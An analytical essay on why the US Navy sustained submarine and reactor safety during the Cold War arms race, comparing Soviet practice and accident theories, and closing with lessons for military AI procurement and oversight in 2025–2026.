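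Soviet missile submarines mattered less to their country's deterrent at first. Early boats had to pass Western submarine hunters before their missiles could reach the United States, according to Cote's study (hosted by the Federation of American Scientists). Both sides apparently assumed that boats still in port when a war began would never get through. This changed in the 1970s, when the Delta class arrived with missiles that could fly about 4,000 miles.

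But Polaris also made the Americans hurry. It took workers and materials away from attack submarines at Portsmouth, and it was one reason the Navy postponed safety work on older boats. Because Polaris made both accidents and delay more damaging, its net effect on safety could have been in either direction.

Public grief probably mattered more in the United States than in the Soviet Union. Congress held hearings within three months after the loss of Thresher, whereas the Soviet Navy kept its inquiries secret. Grief helps explain why SUBSAFE began, but less so why it lasted. The public paid little attention to the loss of Scorpion in 1968, but the Navy gave up its shortened overhauls anyway.

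Rickover also had a more personal reason to fear an accident. In the foreword to Duncan's history, a submarine officer who had worked with Rickover since the 1940s writes that any serious accident "would spell great delay in the project". It would also have given Rickover's many enemies in the Navy an excuse to remove him. As head of the nuclear program, he valued safety partly as a way of staying ahead, because an accident could stop the program altogether. The foreword is an admirer's account, but it is consistent with how Rickover acted, since he had shipyards rip out finished work when a fault was only suspected.

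### Ports that admitted ships on trust

The US Navy also needed foreign harbors, where submarines took on supplies and crews rested. It asked Japan to admit nuclear submarines in June 1961. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Japan's foreign minister wanted more time, because the public still connected anything atomic with nuclear weapons and war. After a second request in January 1963, the foreign minister told parliament that Japan would admit the submarines if their safety was guaranteed, as NZPA-Reuter's *Japan To Let A-Subs Visit* reported. Japan consented in August 1964, after asking Washington many more questions.

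Notes between the US and Japanese governments, in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *米国原子力潜水艦の寄港について* (1964) ("On port calls by US nuclear submarines"), show how much port visits depended on trust in the US Navy. The US embassy wrote that nuclear warships had made more than 100 foreign visits, which host countries had accepted "solely on the basis of U.S. assurances". The Navy promised 24 hours' notice of each arrival, immediate warning of any reactor accident, and no measurable rise in background radiation. Host governments could measure radiation near a ship, but the Navy would not release technical information about its reactors or let foreigners aboard to collect it.

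Even a false alarm could damage this trust. On May 6, 1968, instruments at the port of Sasebo gave abnormally high radiation readings while USS Swordfish was there, but the next day's readings were normal. American experts blamed faulty Japanese monitoring equipment and found that Swordfish had discharged no coolant during its stay. But Japan's press suspected a cover-up, and visits stopped until better monitoring was in place, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. A real leak could have closed far more harbors. A later American document, the *Fact Sheet* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that nuclear ships made up about 40 percent of the Navy's major combatants and called at more than 150 ports, some 80 of them abroad.

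The Soviet Navy depended less on such permission. Rickover told Congress in 1970 that it repaired submarines at sea from large support ships, and that one of these ships, with a single small escort, had kept four submarines operating for six months.

Access to foreign ports gave the US Navy a strong incentive to avoid reactor accidents but little to avoid flooding, since a boat that sank in mid-ocean posed no threat to Sasebo. Sixteen months after Thresher broke up with its reactor aboard, the embassy assured Japan that no accident had ever damaged a reactor plant. That statement makes sense only if it excludes damage that began elsewhere in the ship. Port access therefore helps explain Naval Reactors' record much more than it helps explain SUBSAFE.

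### Who was ahead

How much delay mattered to each side depended on its position in the race. In the 1960s the US Navy led in detecting submarines and in building quiet ones, the two most important skills. By 1958 it had laid SOSUS, a network of underwater microphone lines, off both American coasts and Hawaii. In July 1962 a line off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine crossing the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

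The Navy had learned how loud nuclear submarines were partly by listening to its own. In 1961 SOSUS tracked USS George Washington from the American coast to Britain. Designers mounted the machinery of Thresher and later attack boats on flexible rafts, which kept much of the vibration from reaching the hull. The 55 first-generation Soviet nuclear boats, built between 1958 and 1968, had no such rafts, and their two fast-turning propellers made them even louder.

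Cote calls the period from 1960 to 1980 the "Happy Time" for American submarine hunters. In an article announcing their research, Cote and Sapolsky write that the Navy kept its advantage until the end of the Cold War. The Navy paid for their work, which may have made their verdict more generous. But *Red Perimeter Defeated* (Haas, 2020), a doctoral dissertation on the naval competition up to 1981, also describes the first generation of Soviet submarines as vulnerable and says American naval supremacy was sustained.

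Given its lead over the Soviet Union, the US Navy lost fairly little by spending a few months inspecting a boat. Robert Morse, an assistant secretary of the Navy, told Congress in 1965 that quieting submarines involved no secrets and "no real magic", only many small improvements to pumps, mountings and pipe connections. The Soviet Union could have made the same improvements, but catching up this way would have taken years.

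Speed offered quicker protection, even to a loud boat. A torpedo needs to be about one and a half times as fast as its target to be sure of catching it. The main American torpedo for use against submarines, the Mark 37, ran at 26 knots:

26 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 17 knots

A Soviet boat that could exceed 17 knots therefore had some chance of escaping once it heard the torpedo. Catching a 30-knot submarine required a 45-knot torpedo, which the US Navy did not have in service until 1972. Soviet designers kept pursuing speed and depth, which required small, powerful reactors. This led them to liquid-metal coolant and to the troubles of the Alfa class. This fits the idea that a competitor who is behind takes bigger risks.

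Being behind may not have caused those choices, though. The Soviet Union's first nuclear attack submarines were already fast, and the US Navy had tried a liquid-metal reactor in the 1950s, when it was ahead. Moscow also may not have known how badly it lagged in quieting, and a government responds to the gap it thinks exists. The US Navy hid what SOSUS could do, for example by using only silent equipment to follow the submarines it detected. Most of this evidence comes from the boats the Soviet Union built, with little from the people who ordered them.

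### The warnings of 1969 and 1970

If the Americans could maintain their safety standard only because they led, we would expect the standard to have slipped as their lead shrank. By the end of the 1960s, many of them believed the lead was shrinking fast. On January 5, 1968, a Soviet submarine of the ten-year-old November class followed the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise in the Pacific and proved much faster than American intelligence had thought possible.

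Rickover used the discovery to campaign for a new high-speed attack submarine, and brought Congress worse figures each year:

| Date | American nuclear submarines | Soviet nuclear submarines |
|---|---|---|
| April 1969 | 82 | At least 65 |
| May 1970 | 87 | About 75 |
| Mid-1974, as forecast in 1969 | 106 to 109 | Up to 165 |

At the 1969 hearing, Rickover said that the Soviet submarine force was already superior. The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, complained, "We are going to balance the budget, and lose the Nation." A year later, Rickover told the House Committee on Appropriations that the United States was "on the verge of losing our numerical superiority". The July 1970 news report *Soviet Nuclear Sub. Claim* quotes him as "frankly not confident" that the United States would win a war. One newspaper column on his testimony was titled *U.S. Faces Nuclear Peril or Surrender*.

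Rickover exaggerated the danger. His figure of 165 Soviet boats assumed that Soviet yards would build 20 a year, but by Polmar's count they completed 95 in all of the 1970s. He was right, however, that the balance was shifting toward the Soviets. By 1976, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1976), the American nuclear fleet was smaller than the Soviet one.

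The Navy kept SUBSAFE throughout these years and began issuing certificates with expiration dates. The government responded to losing its numerical lead by building more and faster boats. By May 1979 the Navy had 74 nuclear attack submarines operating, five more than McNamara's limit, according to *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979). That year a House committee advised against emphasizing less capable models until the Navy had at least 90 of the best, according to a U.S. Congress report.

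Rickover complained about Pentagon reviews, which had delayed the high-speed submarine by four years, and about officials who could hold up a project without being responsible for it. He told the House Committee on Appropriations that getting a project approved took more time than developing and building it, but he did not ask Congress for lower standards in order to catch up. If he was right, dropping inspections would have saved little time, because the longest delays came before construction started.

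Rickover's own methods were slow too. In September 1958 the Defense Department asked for a reactor cooled without large pumps. Rickover insisted on first building a full-size version on land in Idaho, on a platform that rolled like a ship. The submarine that used it, USS Narwhal, entered service in July 1969. In 1970 he told Congress that the United States had sent one new type of submarine to sea in ten years, while the Soviet Union had produced at least six in two years. He spoke with some envy of the Soviet practice of building new types in quantity and learning from them, although it had put the same weak steam generators and unreliable cooling into dozens of boats.

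These years are an imperfect test, because the United States lost its lead only in numbers. Cote finds that, by some measures, its advantage in quieting over the second generation of Soviet submarines had grown by the early 1970s. An American admiral could reasonably worry about Soviet shipbuilding and still believe that his submarines would win.

The mid-1980s are a better test, because Soviet nuclear submarines had become quiet and the American lead in quieting was disappearing. In those years the Navy made the SUBSAFE office independent and tightened its audits. The immediate prompts were mixed-up materials and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and bigger defense budgets probably made these changes easier. Still, the timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a navy with a comfortable lead can prioritize safety.

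### Whether safety cost performance

Safety and performance often went together on a new submarine, although the race-to-the-bottom argument assumes that a competitor gives up something useful when it adds safety. Thresher had a reported test depth of 1,300 feet, but the Navy could not use that depth while it considered it unsafe to send its boats below 500 feet. Reliable pipes and a working emergency blow let the boats return to the depths they were built for.

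Quieting a boat took careful work in the same places as keeping it safe. Designers who mounted the machinery on a raft had to supply it with high-pressure seawater through flexible pipes, which Cote counts among the "fiendish engineering problems" of quieting. Each pipe was another place where the sea could get in. Without good quality control, the quieter design would have been more dangerous, so inspectors who checked the piping were protecting the boat's main military advantage as well as its crew.

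Narwhal's reactor used natural circulation, in which heated water rises and cooler water sinks. This can carry heat away from the fuel with little or no help from pumps. Removing the large pumps made the plant quieter, but according to Duncan, Rickover cared more about its simplicity. The design also did without the kind of pump that may have shut down Thresher's reactor when it stopped. Duncan adds that the loss of Thresher strengthened the program's drive for simplicity and reliability.

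The race-to-the-bottom argument assumes that safety and performance conflict. To the extent that safety improved performance, the American case does not fit that assumption. A navy whose submarines dive deeper and run more quietly because of good workmanship has little reason to cut it during a race. The American record therefore cannot refute the claim that racing lowers safety where safety and performance do conflict.

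Rickover told Congress in 1970 that every submarine design was a compromise among speed, quietness, reliability, ruggedness and other qualities, and that emphasizing one could degrade the others. His reactor plants had spare capacity, which took up weight and space that could have been used to make the submarines faster.

Soviet submarines had double hulls, which gave them more reserve buoyancy than American boats but made them very noisy at speed. The United States built quieter boats that were more likely to sink once they flooded. In this tradeoff American designers chose performance over safety, and SUBSAFE reduced the resulting danger by making flooding less likely.

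The US Navy also faced a conflict between safety and time, as Scorpion shows. New valves and a new blow system would have made Scorpion a better weapon by letting it return to 700 feet, but installing them meant more months in a crowded yard, and the Navy chose to have a restricted boat at sea. The conflict was small on a new submarine, but each month of safety work on an old one kept the boat out of the race with the Soviets, and the Navy cut that work much as the race-to-the-bottom argument predicts.

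## Who had the power to enforce safety in each navy

A submarine accident harms a whole country, but the shipyard managers, admirals and ministers who decide how long to spend on inspections each bear only part of the loss. By the 1960s, some American officials had both a strong reason to prevent accidents and the power to delay a submarine. Soviet officers also objected to unsafe orders, but their superiors overruled them.

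### How a country's loss reaches an official

The decision rule in the first section treats a navy as if it were one person. A real shipyard manager gets credit for on-time delivery at once, while a bad weld may not fail until the manager has moved to another job. Let a be the share of the accident loss L that an official feels, and b the share of the value of time V. The official adds safety effort only as long as

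−p′(s) × aL > d′(s) × bV

With the first section's invented numbers (L = 100 and V = 4 per month), the navy as a whole gains from three months of safety work. Suppose the manager bears the full burden of delay but only a tenth of the loss from an accident. The first month of work would cut the risk from 40 to 20 percent, which is worth 2 to the manager, less than the 4 lost to delay. The manager therefore does no safety work, and the navy runs a 40 percent risk against its own interest.

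Long service raises the chance that an official will still be in charge when a design fault causes an accident. If a fault has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident each year, an official who stays for three years has a 14 percent chance of being in charge when it happens. The chance rises to 34 percent over eight years and 82 percent over 33.

A navy can also let someone who gains nothing from speed decide, so that b is close to zero. SUBSAFE does this by letting engineers and auditors block a program manager. But an inspector who loses nothing from delay may demand too much. In the reactor program, by contrast, Rickover was responsible for both delivering the reactors and keeping them safe, and he stayed for 33 years.

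### Rickover's two offices

From 1949 Rickover ran naval reactor work with a single staff that served two agencies. He led both the nuclear power branch of the Navy's Bureau of Ships and the naval reactors branch of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that controlled American nuclear technology. A naval superior who wanted to overrule him on reactor safety also had to deal with the AEC, which the Navy did not command.

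Admiral Rickover's organization, which became known as Naval Reactors, controlled each reactor from design to disposal. Its laboratories designed the plants, and its representatives in the shipyards reported to Rickover, not to the yard. He interviewed the officers who applied to run the reactors, and he usually went on a new boat's first sea trials, so he shared the risk of an accident.

Two decades after Rickover left Naval Reactors, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that managers there asked for minority opinions and, if nobody offered one, had to look for the weaknesses in a proposal themselves. From 1996, the program also taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident. NASA found that Naval Reactors made safety part of every engineer's job instead of leaving it to a separate department.

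Rickover's authority was strongest inside the reactor compartment, where he could order welded seawater pipes. Elsewhere, he could only write letters to the Bureau about the yards' standards.

### Congress, the press and the families

Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946, with nine senators and nine representatives. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Unlike most joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers. Several members served for many years and came to know the technology well.

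The committee and its allies in Congress also kept Rickover in his job. Navy selection boards passed him over for promotion to rear admiral in 1951 and 1952, which would normally have forced him to retire. The Senate held up the Navy's other promotions until a new board chose him in 1953. After he reached retirement age in the 1960s, the government kept him on active duty with a series of two-year appointments.

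In return, the committee had an expert witness who would contradict his own service. Within three months of the loss of Thresher, the committee was questioning the admirals responsible for the boat's design and construction. An official who expects such questions has a stronger reason to worry about an accident that might happen after he has left the post.

But the committee promoted nuclear power as well as overseeing it, and it admired Rickover. A less admiring committee would have had more reason to press him at the July 1963 hearing on Thresher about his own office's delay in approving the procedure for using leftover steam.

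The press and families had a less regular influence. After two destroyer collisions killed 17 sailors in 2017, relatives of the dead attended a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, published as *Recent U.S. Navy Incidents at Sea* (2017). The chairman, John McCain, asked them to stand and quoted press reports about the crews' lapsed training. By then the Navy had removed officers up to the three-star admiral commanding the fleet.

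After Scorpion sank in 1968, families did not have that effect, and Congress held no hearings like those on Thresher. A permanent committee can keep asking questions when the public is not paying attention, though even this one did little in public about Scorpion. Soviet families rarely had the facts they needed to complain. Public criticism by insiders, such as Kolton's letter about Komsomolets, came only at the end of the 1980s, when censorship had loosened.

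### The comparison by Bierly, Gallagher and Spender

Bierly, Gallagher and Spender, three management scholars, have compared the decisions behind American and Soviet attack submarines in two papers. *Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations* (2008) covers 1970 to 2000 and examines how an organization that must avoid failure can still try new things. *Innovation decision making in high-risk organizations* (2014) uses historical evidence from 1970 to 1996 to study who took part in the decisions. It applies actor-network theory, which explains a decision by tracing how people and groups negotiate a shared view of a problem and its solution. Each navy's problem was the other's submarines, although the two navies never negotiated with each other.

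The 2008 paper credits the US Navy's reliability to a "platform strategy". The Navy kept one basic design and changed it a part at a time, for example by adding vertical missile tubes to the Los Angeles class. The Soviet Union instead built several types of attack submarine to try out new ideas.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a common platform can be safer. Suppose a typical design fault appears once in every 30 boat-years. With sixty boats of one design, it would appear in about six months. With six designs of ten boats each, a fault in any one design would take about three years to appear, and the navy would have six sets of faults to find.

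This explanation fits the Alfas better than the early Soviet fleet. The first three Soviet classes were highly standardized, with 56 boats using the same type of reactor plant, yet they had the worst record of all. Standardization makes it easier to repeat a repair across a fleet, but it also repeats any design fault, so a navy needs to prove a design before building it in quantity. The United States had done that with Nautilus and Seawolf, though not with Thresher.

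Bierly and colleagues acknowledge that the platform strategy can also hinder revolutionary changes and reduce flexibility in operations. According to Oxford University Press' summary of the research, the Akula, the last Soviet attack class, was largely a match for the Los Angeles class. The summary also gives a reason for the variety of Soviet submarines that is unrelated to attitudes to risk: Soviet boats had to fight aircraft carriers as well as submarines, while American boats mostly hunted submarines.

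The 2014 paper gives four reasons for the difference in reliability, which James Madison University's *Dr. Gallagher Explains Implications of Innovation in Publication* sets out as general propositions. Each fits much of the submarine record, but each also has an awkward case:

| Reason | How it should help | An awkward case |
|---|---|---|
| Open communication among people who know the technology | They use new technology better and make it more reliable | Portsmouth did not report the results of its joint tests on Thresher in 1962 |
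| Power spread over many groups | They bargain more, choose fewer radical designs and reuse platforms | In the 1960s Pentagon reviews also delayed a useful faster submarine |
| Officials who belong to several groups | They can build a coalition behind a decision | Dmitry Ustinov, described below, worked across Soviet industry, Party and military |
| A strong advocate for safety | Cost and performance goals do not crowd out reliability | Rickover was already a strong advocate when Thresher sank |

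The scholars' fourth proposition is that cost and performance override safety most easily when an organization has no safety advocate and is technologically behind its competitor. This fits the evidence that the American lead made delays easier to accept, but it also implies that someone still has to use that leeway to improve safety.

The studies start in 1970, after the US Navy had lost Thresher and Scorpion and created SUBSAFE, so they compare a reformed American system with the Soviet one and cannot show how the reform came about. With only two navies, they also cannot separate the four reasons from each other or from differences in money and industry. The university's description of the American record as "flawless" is fair for reactor accidents and sinkings after 1970, but not for collisions.

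In *Delegate to Innovate*, Clare, a fellow at a Washington defense think tank, reads Rickover's career almost the opposite way. He argues that American military programs are slow because authority is scattered. He cites Rickover and the general who built the Atlas missile as leaders who succeeded because their superiors gave each of them nearly all the powers needed.

The two readings are compatible because they concern different decisions. Rickover had concentrated authority over reactors, but he needed agreement from the Navy, the Pentagon and Congress to build a new kind of ship. Suppose five offices must each approve a radical design, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing:

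0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Two out of three such designs fail to win approval. Now suppose that any of three offices can stop an unsafe boat, and each has a 50 percent chance of noticing the fault:

1 − 0.5³ ≈ 0.88

Requiring approval from several offices slows new designs but catches more faults, provided the offices judge separately. If one admiral writes the performance reports for all of them, they may be little better than a single office.

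### Who could refuse a Soviet submarine

Many organizations shared the work on a Soviet submarine, but all answered to the same Party leadership. The navy set the requirements, and design bureaus, which were permanent engineering organizations with no real American equivalent, designed submarines to meet them. The shipbuilding ministry ran the yards, and the ministry in charge of nuclear weapons and reactors had much the same role as the US Atomic Energy Commission. A commission for military industry coordinated the work, and the Party's Central Committee could settle disputes.

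The Soviet Union also divided responsibility on paper. But disputes between the navy and industry went to officials who wanted the weapon delivered, and there was no legislature that could take the navy's side or press that could report the argument. Dividing the work therefore let each body blame another, while few had a veto that worked in practice.

Dmitry Ustinov's career shows how closely producers and customers were tied. He ran the armaments ministry, then the military-industrial commission, and from 1965 supervised the defense industry for the Party. In 1976 he became minister of defense, in charge of the services that had to accept the industry's products. Bierly and colleagues think this kind of official holds a coalition together, but Ustinov's coalition was for producing weapons.

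The Soviet navy often joined design decisions late. The leadership approved work on the first Soviet nuclear submarine in 1952, but naval specialists did not review the design until 1954. They objected to its main weapon, a single enormous nuclear torpedo, and the designers replaced it with ordinary torpedo tubes. *Soviet naval ballistic systems* describes a dispute over the first submarine missiles that the navy lost. The navy insisted on firing from underwater, but the missile designer Sergei Korolev opposed this because a surface launch would take less time, and the program went ahead with surface launch.

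The Soviet navy could sometimes change a design, at least when the objection concerned fighting power. Evidence that it could refuse a finished boat on safety grounds is much harder to find. Kolton accused the navy's commander of accepting unfit submarines, which implies that a commander could have refused them. A reviewer for the Naval Submarine League cautions that Russian publications still reveal little about how the overall programs came together. It is safer to conclude that the navy seldom refused boats than that it was unable to.

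Long tenure makes leaders care about accidents only if somebody will hold them to account. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov commanded the Soviet Navy from 1956 to 1985, almost as long as Rickover ran his program, but he did not enforce safety as Rickover did. Many faults of the early boats came to light while Gorshkov was still in charge. But his task was to build a large ocean-going fleet, he reported to a leadership that wanted one, and he could keep accidents from the public.

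Officers further down the chain of command faced the consequences themselves if they objected. K-27's officers protested but obeyed, and K-429's captain gave in to threats and later went to prison for the sinking. In the rule above, such an officer bears much of L because he is aboard the boat, but he has no say over s.

### Certificates that did not stop a ship

The US Navy's surface fleet is a useful test case because it had the same Congress, press and country behind it as the submarine fleet, but no equivalent of Naval Reactors for navigation. In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a cargo ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. In August USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten. Both destroyers were based at Yokosuka, Japan.

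The Navy certifies ships' crews for particular kinds of work, including seamanship. Among cruisers and destroyers based in Japan, GAO found that the share of expired certifications rose from 7 percent in January 2015 to 37 percent in June 2017. By then, more than two-thirds of the expired certifications were at least five months out of date. According to press reports that Senator McCain quoted, the USS John S. McCain had expired certifications in six of ten areas, and the USS Fitzgerald in all ten.

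The Navy's planned schedules had made this almost unavoidable:

| Share of time in the planned schedule | Ships based in the United States | Ships based in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 18% | 33% |
| Training | 26% | 0% |
| Deployment | 19% | 67% |
| Kept ready after deployment | 36% | 0% |

Crews in Japan trained when they could, during or between voyages. The Navy had kept about 100 ships deployed since 1998 while its fleet shrank from 333 ships to 277, so the share of the fleet away from home rose from 30 to 36 percent. Some sailors worked more than 100 hours a week. Vice Admiral Roy Kitchener, interviewed for Navy Times' *How far has the US Navy come since the McCain, Fitzgerald collisions* (2022), said that operations and readiness had been in conflict and that operations had taken priority.

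The Navy knew about the missing training time, which GAO had reported in May 2015. The Pentagon agreed to fix it and said that year that it had revised the schedules, but in August 2017 the new schedules for the cruisers and destroyers in Japan were still under review. The Pentagon had carried out one of the 14 recommendations from the work GAO described to the Senate. GAO could count expired certificates, but it had no power to keep a ship in port. The U.S. Navy's review concluded that pressure to meet operational demands "led those in command to rationalize declining standards".

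An expired SUBSAFE certificate halts a submarine. When USS Boise's certification to dive lapsed in 2017, the submarine stayed at the pier for years, but destroyers sailed that same year with seamanship certifications that were months out of date, which their tired crews still had to catch up on.

The comparison is imperfect because a SUBSAFE certificate covers pipes and valves, while the destroyers' certificates covered skills. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Collisions Part III Maintenance*, Kevin Eyer, a retired cruiser captain, suggests a physical reason for the difference. He writes that a surface ship can sail almost completely broken, but mechanical failure in a submarine can be catastrophic, so submariners refuse to operate without full maintenance funding. Because the total budget is fixed, he adds, their refusal leaves less for surface ships. He blames himself and other surface officers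 for not refusing as well.

Physical danger cannot be the whole answer, since it was just as great on Thresher in 1963 and on Soviet boats throughout. Submariners have also been lax where no outside office enforces a rule. *Submarine Force Has Issues Too* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2018), by a former submarine officer named Kerr, lists four accidents between 2012 and 2016: a collision with a cruiser, the loss of a periscope to a smaller vessel, a grounding and a collision with an escort. Kerr writes that heavy demand for submarines cut into crews' training time at sea. Superiors often assessed a crew in its first days under way, after it had gone more than a month without useful training. The superiors then had little time to correct faults and good reason not to give a failing grade.

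The US submarine force, with officers trained in the same program, enforced strict rules on its hulls and reactors while its ship-handling suffered from the pressures that affected the destroyers. This is fairly strong evidence that an independent veto matters, stronger than a comparison between two countries.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about whether any organization can run a dangerous technology without accidents. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that none can if the technology's parts interact in ways that nobody foresees and are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too fast for people to step in. Serious accidents are then "normal" because they follow from the design, however careful the operators are. Safety devices can make things worse by adding more parts that interact.

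Thresher fits Perrow's account well. Its protections each made sense alone, but the strainers that kept dirt out of its air valves could ice up and block them, and a shutdown to protect its reactor would cut off the power it needed to rise.

In the opposing school, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that seemed to do better than Perrow's theory allowed, in air traffic control, a power company's nuclear plant and flight operations on American aircraft carriers. High-reliability theorists attribute this performance to leaders who put safety first, backup people and equipment, constant training, and a culture in which junior staff can act on a danger without waiting for permission. Naval Reactors matches most of this description.

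Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and reached a conclusion closer to Perrow's. He found many near-accidents in an organization that had strong reasons to be careful. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an alarm system meant to improve safety nearly caused an accident. A guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear on the fence, thinking it was an intruder. The alarm was connected to other bases, and at one in Wisconsin a faulty circuit sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped the fighters on the runway.

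Sagan's main objection to high-reliability theory is political. Organizations have several goals, their members compete, and people who fear blame hide mistakes, so organizations learn much less than the theory's supporters suppose. Portsmouth's unreported joint tests, the Soviet Navy's secret inquiries and the forged steel tests at Bradken are examples. His objection explains the collisions of the Japan-based destroyers better than Perrow's theory does, because certificates that had been out of date for five months were neither a sudden problem nor a hard one to understand.

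The reactor record does not refute Perrow's theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable but gives no rate for them. The American record of no reactor accidents is still compatible with a rate of about one in every 2,000 reactor-years. But the reactor record does show that the rate can differ greatly between organizations running similar machines. Rickover also reduced the complexity itself, for example with Narwhal's natural-circulation reactor, which is the remedy that follows from Perrow's reasoning.

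*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) criticizes both normal accident theory and high reliability theory for using narrow definitions and confusing reliability with safety. A part or a crew can perform as intended and still cause a disaster. Thresher's crew had orders to shut off the steam after a reactor shutdown, and a crew that followed them perfectly would have been reliable but still lost the boat. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) adds that the high-reliability findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. This helps explain why SUBSAFE checks requirements and physical evidence rather than relying on an experienced crew's judgment.

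### The program after Rickover

One objection to the institutional account is that Rickover was exceptional. Few officers could have survived being passed over twice for promotion, charmed Congress for three decades and frightened contractors into rebuilding finished work. If the American record depended on him, other organizations could learn little from it.

Rickover's power also had a drawback that a better-designed system would avoid. In July 1981, when he was 81, he was directing a test of rapid reversal during a sea trial of the new submarine USS La Jolla when it briefly lost depth control. Few people aboard were in a position to overrule him. He left on January 31, 1982, after the Navy secretary persuaded President Ronald Reagan not to extend his service.

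The next day Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982), which turned much of what Rickover had won by personal influence into the formal powers of an office. One director leads the program in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's naval work. The director serves for eight years, and neither department's secretary can shorten the term without the other's consent. The director sets and enforces reactor safety standards, controls design, inspection and repair, and must approve the people who run the reactors. The order also guarantees the director direct access to both secretaries. Congress wrote these arrangements into law in 1984, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy*, so a later president cannot revoke them by executive order.

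The order could not replace everything that had given Rickover power. Congress had abolished the Joint Committee in 1977, and the order gives the director no special access to Congress. The director's eight-year term is much longer than most senior officers spend in one post, but shorter than Rickover's 33 years. Six directors served between Rickover's departure and January 2024, for an average of seven years each. The sixth, Admiral Frank Caldwell, served for more than eight years (Randall 2024, *Naval Reactors Conducts Change of Command*).

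The program kept its safety record after Rickover left. By the estimates of Ølgaard and the World Nuclear Association, American ship reactors ran for about 2,600 reactor-years between 1994 and 2021, starting 12 years after he left. At the Soviet accident rate, that much operation would likely have produced about five reactor accidents, but the US Navy reported none. The designs and officers Rickover left behind deserve part of the credit, but by 2021 few people who had worked for him were still in the program.

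Standards sometimes slipped. In 2007 the Navy removed the captain of the submarine USS Hampton after sailors skipped daily checks of the reactor water's chemistry and falsified the records. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on qualification tests at its nuclear training site in South Carolina. The cheating had gone on for at least seven years. Neither case damaged a reactor. Both resemble the decline in SUBSAFE in the mid-1980s, which the Navy also found before it lost a boat. They suggest that the organization needs regular correction whoever leads it.

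SUBSAFE is further evidence that the American record did not depend on Rickover alone. He never ran the program, and no other leader dominated it in the same way, yet its rules have lasted more than 60 years. He still had some influence on it, since his testimony about Thresher shaped the Navy's thinking and many of its officers had gone through his training.

It is less clear whether an outside organization can copy the design. Krahn's *Naval Reactors (NR)* proposed the program's staff management methods as a model for the rest of the Department of Energy. NASA set up a more independent technical authority after losing Columbia, and the shuttle's 22 later missions without a fatal accident are only weak evidence that the change helped. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about two in three even without any improvement. Rickover told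 people who asked for his secret that no element of the program would work without the others.

Admiral John Richardson's career helps separate the influence of the person from that of the office. He directed Naval Reactors from 2012 to 2015, then became chief of naval operations, the Navy's senior officer. During his time in that post, the certificates of the destroyers in Japan were expiring, and he had to explain the collisions to the Senate. He had brought Rickover's training to the job, but the surface fleet had no office that could keep a ship in port when its crew was not ready.

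## Whether the same conditions hold for military AI

Several conditions helped the US Navy raise its submarine safety standard during the arms race: an undeniable disaster, losses that fell on the Navy itself, parts that inspectors could check, an office that could reject a boat, questions from Congress and a lead over its rival. Most of these conditions are weaker for military AI in 2025 and 2026. Governments could create some of them, but the Pentagon has recently moved in the opposite direction.

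### What a month is worth

In a January 9, 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins." He tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where alignment means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend.

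Hegseth wants the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for buying them. He lists testing, certification, contracting and hiring among the policies that slow new systems down. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials must measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions, but the published strategy includes no requirement to count accidents.

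In terms of the simple decision rule, Hegseth puts a high value on each month of lead (V) and says little about the loss from an accident (L). He may be right about some systems, since people can die in a war if a warning system arrives late, and a new model may make fewer mistakes than the one it replaces. But he doesn't estimate the risk of delay or the risk of accidents. He also applies one ranking of the two to everything from office software to "kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to striking it), although an error about a target does far more harm than an error in office paperwork.

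Hegseth also writes that the United States is ahead of its adversaries. In the 1960s the Navy's lead in quiet submarines let it spend months on inspections, but Hegseth wants to use the lead in AI to go faster. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's head of research, believes the department has historically used too little AI. The speed of change in AI may also explain the hurry. The Soviet Union needed years to make its submarines quiet, but developers can replace an AI model within months, so a military that waits may get little from its lead.

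### Failures without a wreck

A court of inquiry met the day after Thresher sank, because 129 people were missing. If an AI-guided aircraft crashed into its own side's troops, the accident would be almost as hard to hide. But much military AI only estimates and recommends, and its mistakes are easier to hide because they leave no wreckage.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe an algorithm that the Israeli military used to predict, from cell tower data, how many civilians an attack in Gaza might affect. According to a press report they cite, the algorithm did not account for phones that were switched off or for children without phones. If such an algorithm counts too few people, the attack goes ahead and nothing appears to have failed. To find the error, someone has to count the dead afterward and compare the totals. They add that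 militaries may also use AI to assess the results of attacks, in which case the check could repeat the original error.

Human supervision can also hide failures. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. If an officer approves a bad recommendation, investigators may record a human error and leave the system in service.

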